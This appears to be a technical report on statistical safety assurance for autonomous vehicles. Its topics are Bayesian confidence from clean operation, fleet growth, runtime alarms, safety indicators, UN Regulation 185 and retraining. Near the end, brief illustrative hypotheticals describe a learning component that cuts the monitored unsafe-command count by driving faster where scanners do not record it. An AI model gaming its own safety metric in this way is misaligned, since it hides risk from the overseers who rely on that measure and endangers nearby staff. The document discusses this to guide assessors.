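Operators often start with a few vehicles and add more if nothing goes wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, use CBI to work out how fast such a fleet may grow. They calculate the probability that the next period will pass without a mishap, rather than trying to establish a failure rate. Operators often need that probability to decide what to do next.

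The simplest version starts from a prior probability P that the system has no dangerous faults at all and will never cause a mishap. If it does have faults, let s be the chance that they cause no mishap during the period already completed. For a future period k times as long,

probability of no mishap = [P + (1 − P) · s^(k + 1)] / [P + (1 − P) · s].

Nobody knows s, so the assessor uses the value that gives the lowest result. For P = 0.92 and k = 5, that value is about 0.7, and the result is 95%. Such a fault has a 70% chance of staying hidden in the first period and an 83% chance of showing up in the next one. A more serious fault would probably have shown up already, and a milder one would be less likely to show up in the next period.

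| Length of the future period, as a multiple of the past one | Prior probability of no dangerous faults needed for 95% |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 0.95 |

For long periods the prior has to supply nearly all the confidence. For short ones, a year of clean operation makes a real difference.

Suppose a mishap means a serious injury, and the warehouse operator can justify P = 0.92. Five trucks run for a total of 20,000 hours in a year without a mishap. The operator may then plan 100,000 more hours, enough to run all 50 trucks for six months. If those hours also pass without a mishap, the operator has a record of 120,000 hours and may plan another 600,000, enough to run the whole fleet for three years (illustrative figures).

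A growing fleet uses up its allowance faster. If vehicles enter service at a constant rate, the past period t covers a future period of only

(√(k + 1) − 1) · t,

which for k = 5 is 1.45 times the past period instead of five times. In an example from Bishop and colleagues, five vehicles run for 24 months, and then ten more join every month. The period covered at 95% drops to about 10 months when the growth begins. If only three vehicles a month join in the first year of growth, it never falls below 15.4 months.

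The calculation assumes that the vehicles and their use stay the same, and that past trips resemble future ones. Bishop and colleagues think these assumptions are realistic for machines with well-understood tasks in closed sites, such as mines and factories. On public roads, the software changes too often and the pilot fleet is too small to encounter all the conditions of later use. A single mishap also invalidates the argument, because it proves that the system has at least one dangerous fault.

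Few people would claim that a driverless car has no dangerous faults, so Bishop and colleagues replace "never" with "so rarely that it makes no difference over the period in question". In their example, a decision maker is 80% confident that the accident rate is at most 10^-8 per kilometre and wants a 90% chance of no mishap. This gives k = 3, meaning the fleet can next drive up to three times as much as it has driven so far. One test car drives in the first month, three in the second and nine in the third. The fleet then has a record of 13 car-months, enough for another 4.3 months with nine cars. If each car drives 10,000 kilometres a month, a rate of 10^-8 can be treated as zero for about the first 100 car-months. After that, the chance of an accident at that rate is no longer negligible.

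The trucks reach that point early. If they caused serious injuries at the tolerable rate of 10^-6 per hour, they would have a 10% chance of injuring someone in the 100,000 hours after the pilot. The operator therefore needs 92% confidence in a much lower rate, such as 10^-8 per hour (illustrative figures).

### Who carries the risk of the first stage

In the warehouse example, the people who work beside the first five trucks are the least protected. The trucks have no past operation before the pilot, so the formula guarantees no more than the prior. The chance of a mishap during the pilot could be as high as 8%, compared with 5% in later stages. Staff at the pilot site take this risk, while the benefit goes mostly to the operator and to people who meet the trucks later. On public roads, other road users have not agreed to take part. Strigini (2021) notes in lecture slides on driverless cars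 that the public may dislike having risk shifted onto them and being unable to control it.

The method does limit the total chance of a mishap across all stages to 1 − P, or 8%, because a system without dangerous faults never causes one. Starting small also means fewer people are near the trucks when a fault first becomes apparent. But both arguments rely on the prior, which usually comes from the company that wants to start the pilot. If P should have been 0.5, the chance of a mishap could be as high as 50%.

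Making the pilot safer than normal operation also solves only part of the problem. If the operator keeps order pickers out of the aisles or halves the speed limit, the pilot no longer resembles later use, and its hours are weak evidence about that use. A supervisor with a stop button interferes less and can prevent an injury while the truck still logs the unsafe command. The operator could then treat each unsafe command as a mishap. But this would require a prior that the function practically never issues one, which is hard to believe of a learned function whose target allows one every 10,000 hours.

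The objection is therefore about consent as much as probability. A warehouse operator can tell the staff about the risk, involve them in the decision and offer them other work. A car company can't do that with pedestrians, so a public authority has to decide for them, and it should examine the prior independently instead of relying on the manufacturer's assurances.

### When failure records lack detail

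CBI guarantees the most pessimistic conclusion for the evidence the assessor enters. In August 2026, Salako and Muhammad showed that this guarantee can mislead if the evidence omits the type of failure that occurred.

Salako and Muhammad use the example of a safety monitor in a driverless car that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. It can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a hazard. Analysts judge whether each decision was right by comparing it with what happened next. If the monitor intervened, they have to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise, because a safe stop does not show that stopping was necessary. In the illustrative log, the monitor made 50,000 decisions under one set of conditions, with 2 false alarms, 2 missed hazards and 49,996 correct decisions. A coarser log would contain only the total of 4 failures, without separating false alarms from missed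 hazards.

They calculated the results from separate scenarios with a far stricter goal, a combined failure probability of 1.09 × 10^-10 per decision. The assessor is 90% confident that the monitor meets this goal and wants to be 95% confident in some upper limit on the failure probability. Until a failure occurs, it makes no difference whether the log records failure types. After a first failure, the monitor must make more correct decisions before the assessor's confidence returns to 95%, and the analyses differ enormously in how many. The figures below are for a monitor that had made about 9 × 10^11 correct decisions before it failed.

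| What the assessor knows | Further correct decisions needed |
|---|---|
| Only that a failure occurred | about 10^10 |
| The type of failure, and that each type has a probability of at least 10^-15 | about 10^13 |
| The type of failure, but with a lower limit only on the two types combined | no number is enough |

Suppose the failure was a missed hazard. With the coarse log, the assessor considers the probability that a good monitor fails in any way, which is about 10^-10 per decision. With the detailed log, the relevant probability is that of a good monitor missing a hazard. This could be only 10^-15, because a monitor can meet its goal with nearly all its failures being false alarms. The observed failure would then be 100,000 times less likely for a good monitor, which makes it much stronger evidence that the monitor is bad. If the assessor cannot rule out that a good monitor *never* misses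 hazards, then in the worst case the one miss proves the monitor bad, and no number of later successes can change that conclusion.

CBI can give too optimistic a result when an assessor has only the coarse log, even though it already assumes the worst. For any given prior, the result from coarse data is a weighted average of the results for each possible split of the failures, so it can be higher than the lowest of them. Salako and Muhammad therefore recommend calculating the result for every possible split and using the lowest. With two failures, the possible splits are two false alarms, two missed hazards, or one of each.

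The extreme results come from extreme inputs, and few monitors will ever make 10^12 decisions in one set of conditions, but the practical advice still applies to the warehouse. If the trucks' log records only "monitor error", the operator cannot tell whether the monitor stopped a truck for no reason or let an unsafe command through, and the cautious reading of the log may not be cautious enough.

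Other missing details can have the same effect. Popov (2025) objects in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic* that a single failure rate per mile ignores the conditions in which a car drove those miles. Popov separately estimates the failure rate in each set of conditions and how often those conditions occur. In constructed examples, the result can be more pessimistic than CBI's, and even than the prior, although the car had no accidents. That could happen, for instance, if the records show that difficult conditions are more common than the assessor had assumed.

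Doubts about independence can reverse the effect of a clean record. Salako and Muhammad let the assessor assign some probability to successes coming in runs. Clean decisions then raise the worst-case probability at first, but later lower it toward zero. A very long run of successes may mean that the monitor is good or that conditions stayed easy throughout, and in the worst case the second explanation becomes increasingly likely.

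### What can justify a prior for a learned component?

Bishop and colleagues say that several industries already accept Bayesian estimates for physical faults, citing the *Handbook of Parameter Estimation for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Atwood, LaChance and colleagues, 2003), published by the US nuclear regulator. A newly trained neural network lacks the long failure records that pumps and valves have, so its prior has to come from another source.

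Zhao and colleagues argue that it can, and would base the prior mainly on the parts around the network. A simple emergency braking function that does not use machine learning can be verified conventionally, and if it is enough to prevent accidents, confidence in it carries over to the whole vehicle. The prior probability would be the share of similar systems with similar verification that turned out to have no dangerous faults after long use. Simulation without failures could raise it further. Salako and Muhammad add structured interviews with experts, which analysts used in a large study of American nuclear plants, but do not expect them to reveal one correct number. If experts can defend a range of values, the assessor should check whether the conclusion holds across the range. For the trucks it would not, because a prior of 80% leads to a test of 17,300 hours and a prior of 90% to one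 of 8,300 hours (illustrative figures), so a careful assessor would use 80%.

To show with 95% confidence that at least 92% of comparable systems have no dangerous faults, a company would need 36 earlier systems with long records and no such faults. Sceptics can point out that few makers of driverless machines have built that many, and that it is debatable which systems are comparable. Careful development has also produced very unreliable software. Bishop and colleagues recall that the early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and that the first version of the Ariane 5 control system was certain to destroy the rocket.

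Inferring a probability from good practice is largely untested. Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, proposed an experiment to test a theory that makes this inference. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote templates for safety arguments about machine learning for a British defence laboratory, call calculating confidence from such arguments "very much a research topic". Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems*, apply the idea that software may be entirely free of faults only to systems simple enough to be "possibly perfect", and even there they describe expressing the prior as a difficult problem.

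Relying on the monitor does not remove the difficulty, because the monitor's effectiveness depends on which errors the AI makes, as Bishop and colleagues also point out. A prior for the monitor therefore applies only to the vehicle it protects. Popov considers current monitors far from perfect and cites studies in which good object detectors find only about 80% of objects.

The sceptics are more convincing when the system is a learned component on its own. Good scores on a test set and a sound training process are reasons to begin a test, but they don't support 80% confidence in a rate ten times lower than the target. Earlier evidence can count for more when the system has an independent, verified safety function and its makers have checked that the function covers the situations in which the AI fails. Makers cannot count the same evidence twice, so pilot hours that helped to justify the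 prior cannot also be test hours.

With a goal of 10^-5 per hour, CBI shortens the test only if the assessor has a prior confidence of more than about 56% that the trucks meet the goal. An assessor who cannot justify that much confidence should run the ordinary 30,000-hour test. These figures are illustrative.

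## How is the indicator checked once the system is in use?

A clean test shows that one version of the speed function met its target under the test conditions. The warehouse keeps changing afterwards, so the operator has to count unsafe commands for as long as the trucks are in service.

### Why an unchanged component can get worse

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 publications, describes two ways in which a fixed model can decay. In data drift, the mix of inputs changes. For example, moving the deliveries to late afternoon made low sun more common and more than tripled the rate of unsafe commands. In concept drift, the correct answer to the same input changes. If the operator seals the floor with a smoother coating, the trucks need a longer distance to stop, and a speed that was safe before is now too high.

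Denney and Pai also describe practical drift, in which operators gradually loosen a system's safeguards to get more work out of it. Nothing bad happens at first, so nobody notices that the safety margin has shrunk. Denney and Pai compare this to keeping up with motorway traffic when everyone is speeding. In the warehouse, staff might make the runtime monitor less sensitive because the trucks keep stopping for no reason.

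The safety case may also have been wrong from the start, for instance about how often a person is in a truck's path when it issues an unsafe command. The trucks could then meet their target and still injure more people than expected.

Monitoring requires somebody to recognise a hazardous output, but there is usually nobody to label the data once the system is in use. Naveed and colleagues report that engineers therefore often watch for shifts in the model's inputs and outputs. A shift is a reason to investigate but does not give a failure rate. The trucks are easier to monitor because a scanner on the wall can measure afterwards whether a truck could have stopped in time.

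### Setting an alarm

Suppose the operator now has 200 trucks, each running 16 hours a day. Together they run 3,200 hours a day, so at the target rate of 10^-4 per hour they issue 0.32 unsafe commands a day, or 9.6 in 30 days. If m is the expected count, the probability of c or more events is

1 − e^(-m) · (1 + m + m²/2! + … + m^(c − 1)/(c − 1)!).

If the alarm goes off whenever the measured rate exceeds the target, which means at ten or more events, a function exactly on its target would set it off in 49% of all 30-day windows. The table shows the same calculation for higher alarm levels and for a fleet of five trucks. All figures are illustrative.

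| Fleet | Alarm at this many events in 30 days | Chance of an alarm at the target rate | At twice the target | At three times the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 trucks | 10 | 49% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 200 trucks | 14 | 11% | 91% | 99.9% |
| 200 trucks | 18 | 1.0% | 64% | 98.7% |
| 200 trucks | 22 | 0.04% | 29% | 92% |
| 5 trucks | 1 | 21% | 38% | 51% |
| 5 trucks | 2 | 2.5% | 8% | 16% |
| 5 trucks | 3 | 0.2% | 1.3% | 4% |

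An alarm at 18 events is a good choice for the large fleet. It catches a tripled rate almost every time and causes few false alarms, although it misses a doubled rate in about a third of the windows.

No alarm level works for a fleet of five trucks. Together they run 80 hours a day, so at the target rate they would produce one unsafe command every 125 days on average. A 30-day window would have no unsafe commands 79% of the time if the function is on target, and still 49% of the time if its rate has tripled. The five trucks would need 3.3 years to collect the 96,000 hours that the large fleet runs in a month. A small operator therefore has to pool data with other sites that use the same version in a similar way, or accept that it will detect a problem only slowly.

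The large fleet's figures depend on complete records and on the Poisson model. If the log contains only half of the unsafe commands, a tripled rate produces 14.4 recorded events on average, and the alarm at 18 detects the increase 20% of the time instead of 98.7%. The operator would have to lower the alarm level to compensate. If the monthly counts scatter twice as much as the Poisson model predicts, as Pan, Hong and Xie found in counts of Waymo's test cars leaving autonomous mode, the chance of a false alarm rises from 1% to about 5%.

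### Looking at the data every day

The 1% chance of a false alarm applies to a single check of one window. With a check at the end of each 30-day period, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 11%. A manager who checks the last 30 days every morning will see a false alarm in about one year out of three, even though the function never exceeds its target.

A cumulative-sum chart, which the British statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, allows for constant checking. The operator keeps a score that starts at zero. Each unsafe command adds 1, each day subtracts a fixed amount, and the score never drops below zero. To detect a rise from a rate λ₀ to a rate λ₁, the best amount to subtract is

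(λ₁ − λ₀) / ln(λ₁ / λ₀).

For a rise from 0.32 to 0.96 unsafe commands a day, this is 0.58. The score tends to fall at the target rate and climb at the tripled rate. If the alarm is set at a score of 6, a function running at its target rate causes a false alarm about once every ten years, and a tripled rate triggers the alarm after 14 days on average. The check every 30 days has a similar false-alarm rate, about one every eight years, but takes about four weeks on average to detect the change, partly because a window may contain mostly days from before the rise. These figures are illustrative.

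For five trucks, the daily subtraction is a fortieth as large, so detections and false alarms both take 40 times as long to occur. The alarm at 6 would detect a tripled rate after 19 months. Lowering it to 3 shortens that to almost nine months, but causes one false alarm in about 13 years instead of one in 400 years. In both fleets, the trucks issue about 14 unsafe commands before the alarm at 6 goes off. The small fleet takes longer to reach that number, but it doesn't expose more people to danger in that time.

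A confidence sequence answers a different question, namely which failure rates are still compatible with the whole record so far. It is a confidence interval that remains valid at every moment, however often somebody looks. One way to build it is to compare the fit of a candidate rate with the average fit of many possible rates. If the candidate is the target, x is the number of events expected at that rate, and k is the number observed, then one such comparison is

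M = k! · e^x / (1 + x)^(k + 1).

If the true rate equals the target, the probability that M *ever* reaches 20 is at most 5%. The operator repeats the calculation for other candidate rates and keeps those for which M is still below 20. When the lowest remaining rate is above the target, the operator can reject the safety claim with 95% confidence.

After 30 days, the sequence requires 21 unsafe commands to show that the rate is above the target. A single planned check with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm would require only 16, so being able to check at any time takes five more. After a year, in which the target allows 117 unsafe commands, the sequence requires 155. It can then detect a rate only a third above the target, which the alarm for a tripled rate might not detect for a long time.

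However, the confidence sequence responds slowly to a change after a long good record. If the trucks ran exactly on target for a year and the rate then tripled, its lower bound would take about two months to rise above the target, because it averages the new events with the old ones. The operator should therefore use a cumulative-sum chart to detect sudden changes and the confidence sequence to judge the claim over the whole period. All figures are illustrative.

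### Watching precursors when harm is rare

At the tolerable rate of 10^-6 per hour, the 200 trucks would cause one serious injury every ten months, which is too rare to base an alarm on. Unsafe commands are 100 times as frequent, and close stops are more frequent still. If the margin falls below one metre in one encounter in 100, the fleet records 320 close stops a day, and an increase of a fifth would be visible within a day (illustrative figures).

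A frequent precursor is useful only if it rises and falls with the harm. In October 2026, the European Commission presented a study of this relationship to the UN working group on automated driving. According to the summary on GlobalAutoRegs, the study tested two indicators on SHRP2, a set of recordings of human drivers with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with an AUC of 0.883, and the time to collision did so with an AUC of 0.832. An AUC of 0.883 means that the indicator rates a random crash as more dangerous than a random stretch of normal driving 88% of the time.

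This is encouraging, but an operator also needs to know whether a fleet with twice as many short distances has twice as many crashes. That may not be true even if the indicator identifies crashes well, because nearly all short distances end harmlessly and the share that lead to crashes may vary between fleets. The drivers were also human, and a driverless car that always keeps a long distance could still crash because it fails to detect a stationary lorry.

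The trucks' near misses have the same gap, and when low sun blinds the cameras, the number of recorded close stops may even fall.

The target is based on the assumption that one unsafe command in 100 causes a serious injury, and this assumption needs evidence too. Showing with 95% confidence that the share is no higher takes about 300 unsafe commands without a serious injury. At the target rate, the 200 trucks would take two and a half years to issue that many (illustrative figures). Until then, the assumption rests on the hazard analysis.

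Ratiu and colleagues propose meta-SPIs, which are indicators that check the other indicators. One counts losses that occur even though no SPI lower in the safety case has crossed its threshold. In the warehouse, that would be an injury in a month with a normal number of unsafe commands. A single case may be bad luck, but several would mean the precursor does not give enough warning.

### After the alarm

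The share of alarms that are false depends on how often the true rate exceeds its target. Suppose, for illustration, that the rate triples in one month out of 50 and is exactly on target in the others. If the alarm is set at 18 events, two in three alarms are real. The operator should restrict the trucks first and investigate afterwards, since a lower speed limit for a week does little harm if the alarm is false.

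Ratiu and colleagues list restrictions such as lowering speeds, closing off certain areas and, in an extreme case, grounding the whole fleet. The time available to act depends on the size of the fleet and how much the risk has grown. At three times the target rate, a fleet of 200 trucks issues an unsafe command almost every day, while a fleet of five issues one every six weeks.

Investigators look for the cause of each event. Suppose, for illustration, that 12 of the 18 unsafe commands came from the loading door, where one encounter in twenty takes place. If the failures were spread evenly, only about one would have come from there. Because most of the failures occurred at the door, the operator can close it to trucks when the sun is low and let the rest of the fleet return to normal speed.

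The safety case then also has to change. It might exclude low sun from the ODD or add an indicator for encounters at the door. Ratiu and colleagues include new training data among the possible responses, but the old test does not apply to a retrained version. The operator should not raise the threshold just to fit the count, but only if separate evidence shows that unsafe commands cause less harm than the hazard analysis assumed.

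### Feeding the results back into the safety case

Under UL 4600, a crossed threshold means that the claim is false. This rule is easy to audit and hard to dispute. But the result is binary, so 17 events have no effect on the claim but an 18th refutes it, and years of operation without a hazardous event do not strengthen it.

Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, replace the two values with degrees of belief. They use the same uncertainty score as the estimates for separate driving situations, 2 / (r + s + 2) after r successes and s failures, and divide the rest of a claim's total weight of 1 into

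belief = r / (r + s + 2) and disbelief = s / (r + s + 2).

One example is a detector for traffic cones at motorway roadworks. In testing it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001. The uncertainty is then increased because the test data may have been poor.

In a driving simulator, an SPI checks each camera frame and counts a violation if the detector misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. After every ten frames, the method adds the new successes and failures to the evidence. It then shifts part of the belief in the claim to disbelief, in proportion to the violations, so that any violation has an immediate effect. In one drive, the detector missed several cones, probably because they hid one another, and belief in the claim dropped at once and then recovered slowly.

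The penalty is far larger than ordinary counting would produce. Suppose one frame in ten is a violation, which gives the SPI a disbelief of 1/12. The second step then reduces belief by that fraction. Starting from the test result without the extra uncertainty, belief falls from 0.956 to 0.876, whereas adding up the counts would lower it by only 0.0002. Recovering the lost belief would take about 4,400 clean frames, or seven minutes of driving at ten frames a second, and those frames might all show the same row of cones.

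Herd and Heinemann choose this deliberately, because they want a fast reaction more than a correct probability. They also acknowledge that the method treats successive windows as independent. The result is therefore not the probability that the claim is true, and it is not comparable with a 95% confidence level. The choice of SPI is also a problem, because a detector that missed 40% of the cones in every frame would never violate it. Belief in a claim that rests on a 96% detection rate would then keep growing. Outside a simulator, the monitor would also need another source for the true number of cones.

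Denney and Pai's approach, which they call dynamic assurance, measures how much the risk of harm has changed. They start from a diagram that links causes, safeguards and harm, and give each cause a probability and each safeguard a probability of working. They then update these probabilities with operational data by Bayesian inference, and use the diagram to calculate a new probability of harm. The risk ratio is this new probability divided by the approved one.

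In Denney and Pai's example, an aircraft uses a neural network to taxi along the centre line of a runway, and a safeguard switches the network off when its output deviates too far. The safeguard worked in 24 of 32 flight tests, or 75%. To get aircraft off the runway sooner, the operator then allows a larger deviation before the network is switched off. Judged by the original requirement, the safeguard fails in 4 of the next 10 operations, which lowers the estimate to 30 out of 42, or 71%. Denney and Pai also raise the probability that the runway markings are obscured from 5% to 6.7%. With both changes, the probability of leaving the side of the runway increases from 1.6 × 10^-5 to 2.4 × 10^-5, a risk ratio of 1.49. If the operator also delays emergency braking, the probability rises to 2.4 × 10^-4, 15 times the approved level, although no aircraft has left the runway.

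Under the true-or-false reading, the same data refute the claim, because Denney and Pai set the safeguard's threshold at two failures in ten operations and it failed four times. The risk ratio instead suggests a moderate increase within the same risk category. Neither conclusion is secure, because a safeguard that still worked 75% of the time would have a 47% chance of failing three or more times in ten operations and a 22% chance of failing four or more times. Denney and Pai's software currently hides this uncertainty by passing on only the average of each estimate, but they plan to change this.

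The example also counts the six other operations as successes of the safeguard, but assumes the markings were obscured in only four. If the aircraft needed the safeguard only those four times, the safeguard failed every time, and the estimate should be 24 out of 36, or 67%.

Even so, dynamic assurance is the most useful of the three approaches for the warehouse, because it combines indicators that each look acceptable on their own. Suppose the trucks issue unsafe commands at 80% of the target rate, but a person is now in the path 30% of the time instead of 10%. The indicator for unsafe commands is within its threshold, yet the risk ratio for serious injuries is 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 (illustrative figures). The operator still needs fixed thresholds that trigger a restriction without debate, and should set them using the false-alarm calculations above.

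### UN Regulation No. 185

In many countries, makers of driverless road vehicles will soon have a legal duty to monitor them in use. On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum adopted the same rules in two forms. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise each other's vehicle approvals. The parallel global technical regulation, GTR No. 26, falls under a 1998 agreement that has no mutual recognition and includes the United States, Canada and China.

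Regulation No. 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties of the draft on 30 July, and it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, so the earliest it can enter into force is the end of January 2027. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) quotes a UN official who expects entry into force that month. The article mentions 62 parties, so at least 13 would have to object to block adoption. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave "roughly one month" after the June vote, which conflicts with the six-month objection period.

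The global technical regulation was formally established on the day of the vote. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), which reproduces the session report, lists eleven countries and the EU in favour, with Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstaining. The regulation does not bind manufacturers directly. Each party must first take the rules through its own national process and may conclude that it cannot adopt them, as NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains for the United States.

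Under the January draft, as summarised in the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must monitor their vehicles in operation, investigate safety-relevant occurrences, report them to the authorities and use what they learn to revise the hazard analysis. The vehicles must also store safety-related data. The draft sets no numerical performance limits, so manufacturers again set the thresholds. GlobalAutoRegs lists a November 2026 guidance document that covers the structure of the safety case and monitoring after deployment.

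The draft does define which events are reportable, but the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents car manufacturers in the United States, objects to the definitions. An injury counts if the person receives medical attention, which the Alliance says could include getting a bandage from a pharmacy. Damage counts if the vehicle has to be towed, and a driverless car may need towing because of one broken sensor.

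For an indicator, the objection to counting minor injuries is weaker than the objection to counting tows. Minor injuries are more frequent than serious ones, so counting them reveals a change sooner, provided that people report them consistently. The number of tows depends on how fragile the sensors are. A manufacturer could halve it by fitting a stronger bumper, without reducing how often the cars hit things.

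## What happens to a demonstrated rate when the system keeps learning?

When monitoring reveals a problem, developers usually want to retrain the component, and some want it to improve continuously. A frozen component doesn't change after it passes its test, so the result remains valid as long as the conditions of use stay the same. A component can also be retrained away from the machine and released in versions, perhaps weekly or yearly, or it can learn during operation by changing its own parameters.

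### Why a result belongs to one version

Retraining changes which inputs a component fails on, and therefore its failure probability. Developers may intend to correct only the encounters at the loading door, but the parameters they change also determine what the network does everywhere else.

IEC 61508 accepts past operation as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, think it is reasonable to object that this is too harsh, because small changes rarely ruin a system's reliability. In their view, the old evidence is still relevant after a change, but less so, and it is hard to say how much less. Pan and colleagues are stricter about AI systems and require measured results for the exact configuration in use. If a system changes itself and keeps the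 change, they would treat this as a repair that creates a new version, which has to qualify again.

Suppose the warehouse trucks' speed function has completed 30,000 hours without an unsafe command, but in ten versions of 3,000 hours each (illustrative figures). If version i has the rate λ_i and ran for t_i hours, the probability of such a record is

e^(−(λ₁t₁ + λ₂t₂ + … + λ₁₀t₁₀)).

With 95% confidence, the sum in the exponent is at most 3, so the *average* rate over the whole period was at most 10^-4 per hour. The newest version may be much worse, because nine perfect versions followed by one that issues an unsafe command every 1,000 hours would give the same sum. At the same confidence, the newest version's own 3,000 hours limit its rate only to 3 / 3,000, or 10^-3 per hour, which is ten times the target.

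### Updates that come faster than the evidence

Demonstrating the target of 10^-4 per hour takes about 30,000 hours without an unsafe command, and the fleet of 200 trucks logs 22,400 hours a week. If the speed function is updated every week, each version is therefore replaced before it has logged enough hours of its own to demonstrate that it meets the target.

| Time between updates (illustrative) | Hours run by each version | Lowest rate that a clean record can show | Share of its service before the target is shown |
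|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 3,200 | 9.4 × 10^-4 | all |
| 1 week | 22,400 | 1.3 × 10^-4 | all |
| 2 weeks | 44,800 | 6.7 × 10^-5 | 67% |
| 30 days | 96,000 | 3.1 × 10^-5 | 31% |
| 1 year | 1.17 million | 2.6 × 10^-6 | 3% |

Even with yearly updates, people work beside each new version in the large fleet for nine days before its record is long enough to support the claim. A fleet of five trucks would need just over a year per version. With a target of 10^-5 per hour, the large fleet would need three months.

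Updating the component less often would leave enough time to demonstrate each version's rate, but a frozen component can perform worse as the warehouse changes, and a known blind spot remains until the next release.

Learning during operation makes the problem much worse. If each of the 200 trucks learns from its own day's work, there are 200 versions every day, each with 16 hours of evidence. After a day without an unsafe command, the upper bound on a version's rate is still 0.19 per hour, or about one unsafe command every five hours. An assessor could instead make a claim about the learning process, for example that at most 1% of trucks end up above the target rate after a year of learning. Showing this with 95% confidence would take 299 trucks that learned independently. Testers would have to freeze each truck's system and demonstrate its rate, which at 30,000 hours per truck would take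 about nine million hours (illustrative figures).

### How learning can raise the rate

A neural network that trains on new examples can lose what it learned from old ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Rare situations are especially vulnerable because recent data contain few of them. For illustration, the speed function with two blind spots fails in about 7% of encounters with a person crouching behind pallets, which make up one in 10,000 of all encounters. If retraining raised the 7% to 50%, these encounters alone would produce 5 × 10^-4 unsafe commands per hour, five times the target. The share of all encounters handled correctly would fall by only 0.004 percentage points, too little for an ordinary accuracy score to reveal.

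The feedback a component learns from can be biased. Staff complain when a truck stops for no reason, because it holds them up, but hardly anyone reports a truck that passed a little too fast and hit nobody. A component that learns from these complaints will stop less often.

Learning from a runtime monitor's interventions can reduce the share of unsafe commands that the monitor blocks. Suppose, for illustration, that the monitor blocks 99 out of 100 unsafe commands, and the function learns from the blocked ones until it issues only ten of them. It still issues the one that the monitor misses, because nothing corrected it. Just as many unsafe commands reach the motor as before, but the monitor now misses one in 11 instead of one in 100. An operator who still assumed that the monitor blocks 99% would underestimate the risk by a factor of nine.

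Staff also adapt, and may stop looking up at approaching trucks as the trucks get better at stopping. If the share of dangerous cases that end in harm rises from 10% to 20%, the tolerable rate of unsafe commands falls by half, to 5 × 10^-5 per hour (illustrative figures). Tests done when staff were more careful would not reveal this change.

The most awkward case is a component that trains on the safety indicator itself. Suppose, for illustration, that wall scanners record unsafe commands in 80% of the trucks' encounters, and the component learns to reduce the recorded number. It might halve unsafe commands in those encounters but quadruple them in the other 20% by driving faster there to make up time. The recorded rate would fall by half, while the true rate would rise by a fifth. An indicator used as evidence should therefore stay out of the training, as should the recordings it depends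 on.

### Using evidence from before a change

Developers normally expect an update to be an improvement. Conservative Bayesian inference, which assumes the worst case compatible with an assessor's stated beliefs, can combine this expectation with the old version's record. Zhao and colleagues assume that the assessor has confidence θ that the old version's failure rate is at most ε, and confidence φ that the new version is no worse than the old one. Both versions have run without a failure, the old one for n_A miles or hours and the new one for n_B. Each had a constant rate while it ran. If φ + θ is greater than 1 and the old version might be practically perfect, the probability that the new version's rate is at most p is no lower than

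G / [G + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^(n_A + n_B) + (1 − φ)(1 − p)^(n_B)],

where G = (φ + θ − 1)(1 − ε)^(n_A + n_B).

G represents the case in which both versions meet the goal. In the next term, both versions narrowly fail to meet the claim, and clean operation of either one makes this less likely. In the last term, the old version was excellent and the update spoiled it. Only miles driven with the updated version can rule this out, because the old version's record provides no evidence against it.

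In Zhao and colleagues' driverless-car example, the old version needed 69 million miles without a death, given 90% prior confidence, and has completed them. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further miles. If the assessor is 99% confident of this, it needs about 19 million miles without a death, and at 80% confidence it needs about 170 million. The 170 million is more than the old version needed because the assessor has no direct belief about how safe the new version is.

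The same formula gives these results for the trucks, if the old version has completed the 17,300 clean hours it needed given 80% prior confidence in a rate below 10^-5 per hour.

| Confidence that the update made nothing worse (illustrative) | Clean hours the new version needs for 95% |
|---|---|
| 100% | none |
| 99% | 2,900 |
| 95% | 10,500 |
| 90% | 16,400 |
| 80% | 24,300 |

An assessor who could directly defend the same 80% belief about the new version would need 17,300 hours without using the old record. Under these assumptions, the old record therefore saves time only if confidence in the update is above about 89%.

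A longer record of the old version shortens the test required for the new one, but only up to a point. Eventually the record makes the old version look close to perfect, and the assumptions then don't rule out a bad new version. The required test gets longer again, which Salako and colleagues find for all the worst-case priors they examine.

A stronger assumption removes this effect. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, assume that the new version is no worse with probability φ *whatever* the old version's true rate is. An example is a second, independent monitor that can only stop the vehicle, because the new system should then fail only where the old one failed. Even so, an unlimited clean record of the old version leaves the confidence in the new one at

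φ(1 − ε)^(n_B) / [φ(1 − ε)^(n_B) + (1 − φ)(1 − p)^(n_B)].

This equals φ before the new version has run. With φ = 90%, the trucks would still need 8,300 clean hours, the same as with a 90% prior belief in the new version (illustrative figures). Past success, however extensive, cannot replace an argument that this particular update did no harm.

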